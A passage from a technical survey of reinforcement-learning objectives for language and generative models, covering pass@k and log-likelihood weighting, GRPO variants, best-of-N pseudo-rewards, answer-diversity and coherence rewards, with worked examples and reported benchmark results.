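This is REINFORCE with the whole set as a single action. Each response receives the score of its set, and the estimate is unbiased. De Paola and colleagues train their teams of agents this way. With more than $n$ samples, averaging over all subsets of size $n$ reduces the noise. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does this for pass@k.

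GRPO's usual baseline, the group's average score, fails here. If all the responses in a group share one score, subtracting the average leaves zero for every response. Even when scores differ, Walder and Karkhanis point out that subtracting the batch average introduces bias if each score depends on the whole batch. Computing each response's baseline from only the other responses avoids this bias.

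A fixed score for sets also differs from an ordinary reward because the members of each set must be sampled independently from the same policy, which makes the objective nonlinear. If a model could choose both members of a pair together, it would always return A and B and score 1. Two independent samples from a model with only those two answers differ at most half the time, and the model reaches that maximum only when it gives each answer with equal probability.

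### When an unbiased estimate exists

Some infinite-trials objectives are also polynomials, so they have a fixed score on a small set. The negative squared distance to a known response distribution $q$ has degree 2, and its score for a pair is

$$g(y_1,y_2)=q(y_1)+q(y_2)-\mathbf{1}[y_1=y_2]-\sum_y q(y)^2.$$

Two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate of the exact objective's gradient, but substituting the empirical distribution of the same two samples into the squared distance would give a biased estimate of that distance.

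Entropy and the log-probability of success don't have this property. Suppose each sample is either a success, with probability $p$, or a failure. An estimator based on $n$ samples assigns some number $t(c)$ to each possible count $c$ of successes, and its average is

$$\sum_{c=0}^n t(c)\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}.$$

This is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$ for any choice of the numbers $t(c)$. But $\log p$ goes to minus infinity as $p$ goes to zero, which no polynomial does. The entropy of the two outcomes isn't a polynomial either, because its slope becomes infinite as $p$ goes to zero, even though its value stays finite. Walder and Karkhanis cite a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov that includes the converse, that every polynomial of degree at most $n$ has an unbiased estimator from $n$ samples. They use the theorem to show that an unbiased estimator of pass@k needs at least $k$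 samples.

The impossibility applies to estimators that use only the sampled outcomes. A language model also provides the probability of each complete response, so $-\log\pi(y)$ estimates the entropy of complete responses without bias from a single sample. This doesn't work for the entropy of final answers, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer and the model doesn't directly provide their total probability. It doesn't directly provide the probability of success either, which is a sum over all correct responses.

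Drawing a variable number of samples also gets around the theorem. The pseudo-reward of $\log p$ is $1/p$ for a correct response and zero otherwise. The number of attempts up to and including the first success averages exactly $1/p$, so it is an unbiased estimate of the pseudo-reward for a correct response. But this takes a thousand attempts on average for a problem that the model solves with probability $1/1000$.

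### What plug-in estimates cost

Most training programs use a fixed number of samples and accept some bias. The plug-in estimate replaces the true distribution with the empirical one, and by Jensen's inequality it underestimates a concave objective on average. For entropy with $m$ possible outcomes and a large number $n$ of independent samples, the shortfall is roughly $(m-1)/(2n)$. A robot that visits 43 states equally often would need about 210 independent observations to reduce the shortfall to 0.1. De Paola and colleagues prove a guarantee for the same estimate, but it is very loose. Their formula requires about 1.7 billion observations for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

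The approximation is not useful when there are far more possible responses than samples. If a model gives eight different responses to a prompt, each has an empirical frequency of 1/8 and a plug-in pseudo-reward of $\log 8\approx2.08$, up to a constant, even if one of them has a true probability of one in a million and should get 13.8. After centring, all eight rewards are zero, so the group provides no gradient.

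The plug-in estimate of the log-probability of success is $\log 0$ when a group contains no correct response. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. The usual fix, adding a small constant inside the logarithm, keeps the estimate finite but introduces its own bias.

Whether plug-in bias is an error depends on the goal. A program that gives every sample in a group the score $F(\hat d_n)$ follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[F(\hat d_n)]$, the finite-trials objective. For the three-answer model, the entropy of the distribution is 0.802, but the average entropy of a pair of samples is only 0.319. With groups of two, the program optimises the second number, which is the right objective if the goal is varied pairs but only a substitute if the goal is a varied distribution. The substitute approaches the intended objective only as the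 group grows. The group size is therefore part of the objective, and changing it to save computation also changes what the model learns.

### Which goals have a fixed reward

| Goal | Larger object with a fixed reward | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ of one run | The run's history | Memory, and NP-hard planning in general |
| $F$ of several runs in sequence or with communication | The joint history | The same, with a larger state |
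| A score for $n$ independent samples | The set of $n$ samples | All samples must come from the same policy |
| A polynomial $F$ of the expected distribution | A set with as many samples as the degree | The same restriction |
| Entropy or log-probability of success, from outcomes alone | None of fixed size | Bias, or an unlimited number of samples |

Only the first two rows are fully ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Bellman equation and a deterministic optimal policy. In the next two, the reward is fixed and REINFORCE is unbiased, but the best policy may be random. In the last row, the reward must depend on the policy, and no fixed number of outcomes is enough to estimate the objective without bias.

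## Language models: objectives that depend on the probability of a correct answer

When developers train a language model on mathematics or code, a program usually checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Many objectives for such training depend on the response distribution through just one number per prompt, the probability $p(x)$ that a response to prompt $x$ is correct. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write them all as

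$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p_\theta(x))\big]$$

for some increasing function $h$. They show that several popular algorithms, GRPO among them, are stochastic gradient ascent on an objective of this form, each with its own $h$.

### A weight on each prompt

The success probability is the sum of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over the correct responses, so its derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. By the chain rule, the pseudo-reward is $h'(p(x))$ for a correct response and zero for a wrong one, and the gradient is

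$$\nabla_\theta J_h=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(p_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The pseudo-reward is therefore the ordinary 0/1 reward times a factor that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so in this case the reduction amounts to reweighting prompts.

| Objective | $h(p)$ | Weight $h'(p)$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
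| Pass@k, with $k=8$ | $1-(1-p)^k$ | $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ | 3.83 | 0.0625 | 0.0000008 |
| Log-likelihood | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, idealised | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

The last row arises because GRPO divides each centred reward by the group's standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for 0/1 rewards. Davis and Recht derive the arcsine by assuming an infinitely large group and no small constant in the denominator. For a finite group, they show that the weight is a polynomial in $p$. With eight samples, the weight is 2.33 at $p=0.1$ and never exceeds $\sqrt7\approx2.65$.

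The arcsine is also not concave. Its slope falls until $p=0.5$ and then rises, so the guarantees for concave objectives do not apply to the objective that GRPO implies.

A prompt's contribution to the gradient depends on both the weight $h'(p)$ and $\nabla p$, which shrinks when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The gradient $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses. Including the weight, the multiplier on that difference is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO, which is largest for prompts that the model solves half the time, where $h'$ is smallest. The multiplier is $1-p$ for log-likelihood, and for pass@8 it peaks at $p=1/9$.

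### Shaping advantages and choosing an objective

An advantage is the number by which an algorithm multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability. Developers often adjust advantages directly, without writing down an objective. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show how to recover the objective. Suppose an algorithm multiplies the average gradient over correct responses by $\omega_+(p)$ and the average over wrong ones by $-\omega_-(p)$. With exact averages, these two gradients are $\nabla p/p$ and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so the algorithm climbs the objective with

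$$h'(p)=\frac{\omega_+(p)}{p}+\frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}.$$

For GRPO, both multipliers are $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives the arcsine again. A variant of GRPO that Chen and colleagues designed for pass@k maximises $\tfrac2k\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$. The developers of the model Kimi 1.5 sampled prompts in proportion to $1-p$. Combining this sampling with GRPO gives $h(p)=\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which still increases up to $p=1$.

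A developer can also start from any differentiable $h$ and optimize it by changing one line of existing GRPO code, although putting the observed success rate into $h'$ biases the gradient for that $h$. Some choices of $h$ reach their maximum below perfect accuracy. For example, Thrampoulidis and colleagues add $\lambda$ times the entropy of the success-or-failure outcome to GRPO's arcsine to guard against overfitting. With $\lambda=2$, this objective is highest at a success probability of about 0.76.

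### Estimating the pass@k gradient

In their main experiments, Walder and Karkhanis draw 16 responses to each prompt and consider every subset of size $k$. A correct response's reward is the fraction of these subsets in which it is the only correct response, and wrong responses get zero. For $k=8$, a lone correct response gets 0.5, two correct responses get 0.27 each, and nine get 0.00008 each. The average reward of a correct response is $h'(p)/16$, so the sum of the group's policy-gradient terms equals the exact gradient on average.

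They trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark and on short programming tasks, then tested the models on held-out problems. The table compares the results, in percent, of training on pass@1 and on pass@8.

| Model and subject | pass@1 after training on pass@1 | pass@1 after training on pass@8 | pass@8 after training on pass@1 | pass@8 after training on pass@8 |
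|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

Training on each objective gives the best score on that objective's own metric, but differences of about a point may be noise. For Llama trained on pass@1, the second attempt at a coding problem adds 0.07 points and the next two together add 1.77. This is impossible for a single fixed model, because each further attempt must add less than the one before.

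Training on pass@1 stalled on the easy public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Training on pass@8 gave higher scores even on pass@1, with 26.7% versus 2.0% for Gemma and 29.7% versus 3.3% for Llama. On MATH, Walder and Karkhanis also tried training on pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to pass@1. This matched the pass@1 score of ordinary training and improved pass@k for every larger $k$ they measured.

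### Log-likelihood as a mixture of pass@k objectives

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single $k$. The series for the logarithm is

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

and $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Differentiating gives $\nabla\log p=\sum_k\tfrac1k\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$. Log-likelihood is thus a mixture of all the pass@k objectives, and expected reward is its first term.

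Their method, MaxRL, averages the log-probability gradients of the correct responses and ignores the wrong ones. With $N$ samples, the expectation of this average is exactly the gradient of the first $N$ terms of the series, so here too the objective depends on the group size. The weight on a prompt is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. The version they run also subtracts the average gradient over all responses, to reduce noise, and skips prompts with no correct response. Skipping them removes the last term of the series, leaving $N-1$ terms. With 16 samples and $p=0.01$, the weight is then about 14, compared with 100 for the logarithm itself.

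Tajwar and colleagues consider log-likelihood the principled objective because supervised learning uses it. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem with one right final answer, if we treat the reasoning as an unobserved step toward the answer. Davis and Recht point out that this interpretation fails when a prompt has several correct responses, as most programming tasks do.

The experiments cover four settings:

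- In image classification on ImageNet, where exact log-likelihood training is possible, MaxRL came close to it when given enough samples. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with 1,024 samples per image.
- On a million randomly generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO, a standard method for expected reward, with 128.
- A model with 360 million parameters trained for 50 epochs on grade-school mathematics. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and lost much less pass@k.
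- Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 and needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same pass@k.

### Weights that depend on the other prompts

In all the objectives so far, a prompt's weight depends only on its own success probability. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction. It defines the weight on prompt $x$ as the functional derivative $w(x)=\delta U/\delta p(x)$, where $U$ is a functional of the whole function $p(\cdot)$. If $U$ is an average of $h(p(x))$, the weight is $h'(p(x))$. If $U$ is the variance of the success probabilities across prompts, the weight is $2p(x)-2\,\mathbb{E}[p]$, which depends on every other prompt through the mean.

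CurveRL uses $U=\mathbb{E}_x[\log F(p(x))]$, where $F(p)$ is the share of recent prompts with a success rate of at most $p$. The weight is $f(p)/F(p)$, where $f$ is the density of those success rates. It is larger for prompts that are hard relative to the others and for success rates that many prompts share. For example, if 40% of recent prompts had one success in eight and 20% had two, their weights would be $0.4/0.4=1$ and $0.2/0.6\approx0.33$, up to a common factor. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight is $1/p$, the same as for log-likelihood.

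The algorithm computes $F$ from the last ten batches and holds it fixed while differentiating. $F$ has to be fixed because, if it always matched the current policy, $F(p(x))$ would be uniformly distributed whatever the policy, and $U$ would be constant. CurveRL therefore follows the derivative of a slightly different objective at each step, and no fixed objective rises throughout training.

Sun and colleagues trained the same two Qwen3 models with eight samples per prompt. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

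| Method | 1.7B pass@1 | 1.7B pass@64 | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 16.1 | 32.6 | 25.1 | 43.7 |
| MaxRL | 16.9 | 37.7 | 26.4 | 48.7 |
| CurveRL | 17.1 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

The results support MaxRL's advantage over GRPO, which is about five points on pass@64. CurveRL's 2.2-point lead over MaxRL on the smaller model is less certain, because changing the window from ten batches to one or fifty lowered scores by about as much on a slightly different set of benchmarks. On pass@1, CurveRL leads MaxRL by at most 0.3 points on either model.

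### Why $h$ should matter at all

For a single prompt, every increasing $h$ has the same maximiser, $p=1$. Davis and Recht extend this to many prompts. If the model is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, it answers every prompt correctly under any increasing $h$. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to plain expected reward. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard classification losses, which usually give similar classifiers given enough data. The reported gains must therefore come from finite training, parameters shared across prompts, or sampling noise.

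With finite training, the choice of objective can make a large difference even with one prompt. If the probability of a correct answer is $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, going from 1% to 50% takes about 108 units of time for expected reward, 20 for GRPO's arcsine and 6 for log-likelihood. Going from 50% to 99% takes about 108, 20 and 103. Log-likelihood is the fastest of the three when $p$ starts low, which fits the stalled runs on ImageNet and ARC-AGI-1. But part of the difference is scale, since expected reward would get from 1% to 99% as quickly as GRPO if its learning rate were multiplied by 5.5.

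Shared parameters can change the optimum. Suppose a small model can succeed on prompt A with probability $t$, but then succeeds on prompt B with probability only $(1-t)/2$.

| Objective | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GRPO's arcsine | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
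| Pass@8 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

The pattern resembles Walder and Karkhanis's results on mathematics and code, where pass@8 rose and pass@1 fell. In such cases, the best $h$ depends on how many attempts users will make and whether they can recognise a correct answer.

Sampling noise limits every method in this family, since no weighting can produce a learning signal from a group without a correct response. The quality of the estimator may matter as much as the objective. On ARC-AGI-1, Walder and Karkhanis also tested an earlier pass@k method that requires $k$ to equal the group size and so uses only one subset. Both estimators are unbiased, but Gemma reached a pass@1 of only 6% with the earlier method, compared with 26.7% with $k=8$ and averaging over subsets.

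### Separating the causes

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that most comparisons between these methods change several things at once. A new advantage formula may shift weight towards harder prompts, alter the balance between reinforcing successes and suppressing failures, and change the overall size of the gradient, which acts like a change in learning rate. For example, one pass@8 method makes all three changes because it gives credit only to a response that is the sole success in its group of eight.

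They varied these factors separately while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 programming problems. To vary difficulty alone, they set both multipliers, $\omega_+$ and $\omega_-$, proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$. By Thrampoulidis and colleagues' formula, this gives a weight proportional to $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, which is the weight for pass@$\alpha$. For the 7B model, $\alpha=2$ improved pass@k by 5% over GRPO. For the 32B model, the results favoured $\alpha=1$, which is expected reward. This is consistent with Davis and Recht's scepticism, at least for larger models. However, weights designed for pass@k gave the highest final pass@100 at both sizes.

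Decugis and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between signal and noise. The model may learn more from harder prompts, but concentrating on them wastes the rest of the batch. If half the prompts in a batch of 256 have $p=0.1$ and half have $p=0.9$, the pass@8 weights reduce the effective batch size to 128. As the model improves, fewer hard prompts remain, so the weights waste more of the batch.

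Their results on the balance between successes and failures are harder to reconcile with a theory based on $h$. They divided the multiplier on failures by a constant $\delta$, which gives $h'(p)=1-p+p/\delta$. For $\delta=0.5$, this is $1+p$, which only mildly favors easy prompts, yet the effects on training were large. Stronger suppression of failures kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but nearly all the change in the model's output layer lay along a single direction, and pass@100 fell. Stronger reinforcement of successes made entropy collapse. With exact gradients, the balance would matter only through $h'$, because its only other effect is to add a constant to every advantage for a prompt. The effects probably come from small groups and from the clipping rule in their training program, which treats positive and negative advantages differently.

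Their own method, FADE, adjusts both factors during training. It starts with $\alpha=3$ if the average success rate is low and reduces it to 1 by the time that rate reaches 0.6, which moves the difficulty weighting from pass@3 to expected reward. It also suppresses failures more strongly once entropy falls below a target. FADE reached its best pass@1 score 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting on the 7B model, and 2,000 steps sooner on the 32B model. Walder and Karkhanis's switch from pass@8 to pass@1 also gives hard prompts extra weight early in training and ends with expected reward.

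## Language models: objectives for best-of-N sampling, diversity and answer distributions

For a single prompt, every objective that rises with the probability of a correct answer is maximized by always answering correctly. Other nonlinear objectives change which policy is best. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want answers of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and half want 150, and each user's loss is $((\text{length}-\text{target})/256)^2$. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the average reward leads to a model that always writes 100 tokens, a length no user wants. But many applications use best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one that scores highest on the user's own criterion. A model that varies the length of its answers then does better, because at least one answer is likely to suit each kind of user.

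Takakura and colleagues solve an equivalent example exactly, without a KL penalty. For $N=2$, the best policy spreads its lengths evenly between 50 and 150 tokens. For larger $N$, the lengths concentrate near the two ends, and for $N=8$ about 84% lie within 10 tokens of a target.

| Policy | Average loss, one response | Average loss, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 tokens | 0.038 | 0.038 |
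| Lengths spread evenly (best for $N=2$) | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Best policy for $N=4$ | 0.065 | 0.007 |

The policies that perform best under best-of-N selection perform worst when only one response is sampled. As with entropy, no fixed reward for single responses can make the evenly spread policy the unique optimum.

### Non-linear GRPO

Takakura and colleagues maximise

$$F(\pi)=g\big(R_1(\pi),\dots,R_m(\pi)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

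where $R_i$ is the expected reward on criterion $i$ after selection for that criterion, and $g$ combines the criteria, for example by a weighted sum. Their algorithm, non-linear GRPO, repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. Sample $M$ responses from the current model and score them on every criterion.
2. Treat these samples as the whole distribution, with probability $1/M$ each, and compute the functional derivative of $g(R_1,\dots,R_m)$ there.
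3. Subtract the group's average from these pseudo-rewards and use the results as advantages.
4. Take GRPO's usual small step, with its KL penalty.

A developer can therefore keep an existing GRPO program and replace only the reward function. If the objective is a function $g$ of several criteria $R_i$, then by the chain rule its pseudo-reward is a weighted sum of the pseudo-rewards for each criterion, with weights $\partial g/\partial R_i$. If $g$ is a smoothed minimum, the criterion with the lowest score gets the most weight. For example, with $g=-\tfrac1{10}\log(\tfrac12e^{-10R_1}+\tfrac12e^{-10R_2})$ and scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the criterion that scores 0.5 gets 88% of the weight.

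The practical version uses a different KL penalty from the theory. Its loss includes a common term that, as Shah and colleagues showed, in effect penalises the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

### The pseudo-reward for best-of-N

Let rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and let $C(r)$ be the probability that a response scores at most $r$. All $N$ responses score at most $r$ with probability $C(r)^N$, so the expected reward of the best one is

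$$R(\pi)=r_{\max}-\int_0^{r_{\max}}C(r)^N\,dr .$$

Adding probability to a response $y$ raises $C(r)$ at every $r\ge r(y)$ and has no direct effect below that. Differentiating under the integral gives

$$r_\pi(y)=-\int_{r(y)}^{r_{\max}}N\,C(r)^{N-1}\,dr .$$

The factor $N\,C(r)^{N-1}$ is $N$ times the probability that the other $N-1$ responses all score no higher than $r$. Improving a response's reward therefore counts in proportion to the probability that the response is the best of the $N$.

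Suppose a group of four responses has rewards 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and $N=2$. The top response has a pseudo-reward of 0. Between rewards 0.6 and 1.0, $C$ is 3/4 and the factor is 1.5, so the response with reward 0.6 gets $-0.4\times1.5=-0.6$. The factor is 1 between 0.2 and 0.6, so the response with reward 0.2 gets $-0.6-0.4\times1=-1.0$. The factor is 0.5 between 0 and 0.2, so the response with reward 0 gets $-1.0-0.2\times0.5=-1.1$.

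| Reward | Centred reward | Pseudo-reward, $N=2$ | Centred pseudo-reward, $N=2$ | Pseudo-reward, $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | −1.1 | −0.425 | −0.452 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.0 | −0.325 | −0.452 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.075 | −0.427 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.675 | 0 |

With $N=2$, the pseudo-reward widens the gap between the two best responses and narrows the gap between the two worst. With $N=8$, it distinguishes almost only between the best response and the rest. When there are several criteria, this allows for specialized responses, because a long answer loses little by scoring badly with users who want short ones.

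The same method covers soft best-of-N, in which selection multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ and rescales. With $Z$ as the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ and $\bar r$ as the expected reward after selection, the pseudo-reward simplifies to

$$r_\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

Oddly, this objective can penalize mediocre responses much more than terrible ones. If $\tau=0.1$ and $\bar r=0.8$, a response with reward 0.7 gets a penalty about 137 times as large as one with reward 0, because selection almost always discards the terrible response but often lets the mediocre one through. This is reasonable only if every user applies the selection step. The convergence guarantees don't cover this objective, because it need not be concave.

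### The error from a small group

The best-of-$N$ objective is the expected value of a fixed score on a set of $N$ samples, so, as with pass@k, it has an unbiased gradient estimate whenever the group size $M$ is at least $N$. The plug-in estimate has some bias because it counts each response among its own competitors. In the group of four above, with $N=2$, the unbiased method gives the two worst responses equal pseudo-rewards, while the plug-in estimate gives them pseudo-rewards that differ by 0.1. However, the plug-in estimate also works when $N$ is larger than the group.

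Takakura and colleagues bound its error. If $e(y)$ is the error in the pseudo-reward of $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac12\big(\max_y e(y)-\min_y e(y)\big)\Big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{N^2(N-1)^2\,r_{\max}^2}{M}.$$

The bound falls as $1/M$ and doesn't depend on how many different responses are possible. This is an advantage over estimating the entropy of responses from their frequencies, and it arises because best-of-N depends on responses only through their reward, a single number. But the bound is loose. With rewards up to 1 and the experiments' group size of $M=8$, it is 0.5 for $N=2$ and 18 for $N=4$, although the squared error for $N=4$ can't exceed 4. The convergence theorem for inexact updates adds twice this error divided by $\beta$, which is 10,000 for $N=2$ and the length experiment's $\beta=0.0001$, so the theory gives no useful guarantee at these settings.

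Results were more encouraging in a simulation that compared estimated and true changes in the objective over 100,000 trials, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Larger $N$ needed larger groups, but the bias had nearly disappeared once $M$ reached $N$.

### Experiments with best-of-N

The length experiment used the targets of 50 and 150 tokens from the example above. Takakura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct for 3,000 iterations on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. Response lengths were roughly uniform before training. Ordinary GRPO on the average reward concentrated them around 100 tokens, while non-linear GRPO produced both short and long responses. The split became sharper as $N$ rose from 2 to 16, even though the group size stayed at eight. This matches the exact solution, so the algorithm found the right kind of policy despite the small groups.

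Their other experiment trades off helpfulness against harmlessness, using human preference data from Anthropic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for best-of-four on both criteria, with different weights on the two, and compared it with ordinary GRPO on the weighted sum of rewards. A controller adjusted $\beta$ to hold both methods near a KL divergence of 0.1 from the starting model, so that differences in drift would not confound the comparison. Reward models larger than those used in training scored the results.

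Non-linear GRPO gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than ordinary GRPO with best-of-four at deployment, but did not beat it with a single response, the case ordinary GRPO optimises. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B. So the method doesn't produce a better model in general, and a developer has to know how people will use the model before choosing the objective. The experiment doesn't show how the method compares with others designed for best-of-N, and no human judged the responses.

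### A target distribution for answers

Best-of-N depends on a response through its reward, but diversity and consistency depend on which final answer it reaches. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* treats these goals as a game between a policy and a reward-setter. Let $z(y)$ be the final answer of response $y$, and let $\nu(z)$ be the total probability of all the responses that end in answer $z$. The reward-setter chooses a target distribution $q$ over answers, and each response earns $\beta\log q(z(y))$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a fixed target is

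$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(z(y)).$$

This policy changes how often each answer occurs, but lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer keep their relative frequencies from the reference model. The target $q$ is another way to write a reward, since any reward $r$ on answers corresponds to $q\propto e^{r/\beta}$. By Fenchel duality, the right target for a concave objective comes from the objective's derivative at the current answer distribution.

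If the goal is to maximise the entropy of answers, the target is $q(z)\propto\nu(z)^{-1/\beta}$. For answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $\beta=1$, the target probabilities are about 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61. The reward is $-\log\nu(z)$ plus a constant, which a program can estimate as minus the logarithm of the answer's share of the group. If five of eight responses reach one answer, two reach another and one reaches a third, the estimated rewards are 0.47, 1.39 and 2.08. Tianjian Li and colleagues introduced this inverse-frequency reward in 2025 as a heuristic, and in the game it follows from the entropy objective.

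A bounded alternative is $1-\hat\nu(z)$, where $\hat\nu(z)$ is the share of the group's samples that give answer $z$. For shares of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, the reward is 0.375, 0.75 and 0.875. This reward comes from maximising the probability that two sampled answers differ, and pairs of samples give an unbiased estimate of that probability.

Neither reward depends on whether an answer is correct. On a mathematics problem, the rarest answer gets the highest reward even if it comes from an arithmetic error, so a diversity reward needs to be combined with a correctness reward.

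The paper also says the game converges if the two players alternate exact best responses. This is false for entropy, as it was for the squared distance. Suppose there are two answers, the reference model gives A 60% of the time, and $\beta=0.5$. Starting from the reference model, the entropy game moves the probability of A to 0.40, then 0.77, 0.12 and 0.99, while the optimum is 0.53. The theorem the paper cites is about two blocks of variables that minimise the same function, but here one player minimises and the other maximises. The paper's practical algorithm takes small GRPO steps, so this error doesn't rule out convergence in practice.

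### Rewards for agreement

The paper's language-model experiments test coherence, not diversity. A model is coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to a question and a paraphrase of it. The ideal target is the normalised geometric mean of the two distributions, which gives an answer zero probability if either distribution does. If the distributions over three answers are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), this target is about (0.83, 0.17, 0), while the ordinary average is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

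Samples are too sparse to estimate the geometric mean, so Coherence-GRPO replaces it with a majority vote. It pools the responses to both versions and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer. A variant, Pairwise-GRPO, rewards each response for its average similarity to all the others, so it doesn't need to extract an exact answer. Neither method uses the correct answers in training.

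These rewards make the two versions agree, but they also push both towards whichever answer is already most common, which reduces entropy. Always giving A is as coherent as always giving B, and a mixture of the two is less coherent than either, so minimising disagreement is not a concave maximisation problem and the outcome depends on where the model starts. Training improves accuracy only if the most common answer is right more often than a randomly sampled one.

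Researchers trained three small models for up to 3,200 steps, with one paraphrase per question. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and TriviaQA factual questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K, majority reward | GSM8K, similarity reward | TriviaQA before | TriviaQA, majority reward | TriviaQA, similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
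| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.7 | 81.5 | 82.9 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 45.5 |

On GSM8K, both rewards improved all three models, although the confidence intervals before and after training overlap for Llama with the majority reward. On TriviaQA, the majority reward had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the same factual answer can be worded in many ways, and exact matching treats different wordings as disagreement, while a similarity score does not. Phi-3's exact-match score rose by 13.5 points, but its F1 score, which gives credit for partial word overlap, rose by only 7.8, so some of the gain may be in phrasing rather than knowledge.

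The paper compares its trained models only with the untrained ones. A majority vote over responses to the original question alone might do as well, so the results are stronger evidence for training on agreement than for using paraphrases. The paper also includes a synthetic test with 10,000 reasoning traces and 10 answers, in which its method reached 100% accuracy and REINFORCE stalled at about 80%. But the difference in that test comes from computing the baseline within each group, so it provides no evidence about the game.

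### Image and molecule generators

More direct tests of diversity come from flow and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a molecule in many small steps. The distribution of finished samples replaces the response distribution, and the functional derivatives are the same.

De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) apply the reduction literally in *Flow Density Control*. In each round, they compute the pseudo-reward at the current model and give it to a standard fine-tuning algorithm, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. Their solver, Adjoint Matching, needs the gradient of the pseudo-reward with respect to the sample, such as the pixels of an image. For entropy, the pseudo-reward $-\log p(x)$ is hard to compute for a diffusion model, but its gradient is easy to obtain because the model already estimates the gradient of $\log p(x)$ to generate samples.

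They compared the method with Adjoint Matching on the ordinary expected reward. The first two tests in the table used small artificial problems and aimed to improve the worst or best 1% of samples. In the third, they trained FlowMol, a generator of small molecules, to find a few molecules with very low energy, so a higher score means lower energy.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Expected reward | Flow Density Control |
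|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding disasters | Average cost, worst 1% | 262.5 | 288.2 | 90.0 |
| Finding rare successes | Average reward, best 1% | 66.6 | 55.5 | 596.1 |
| Molecules | Average score, all samples | – | 29.1 | 27.5 |
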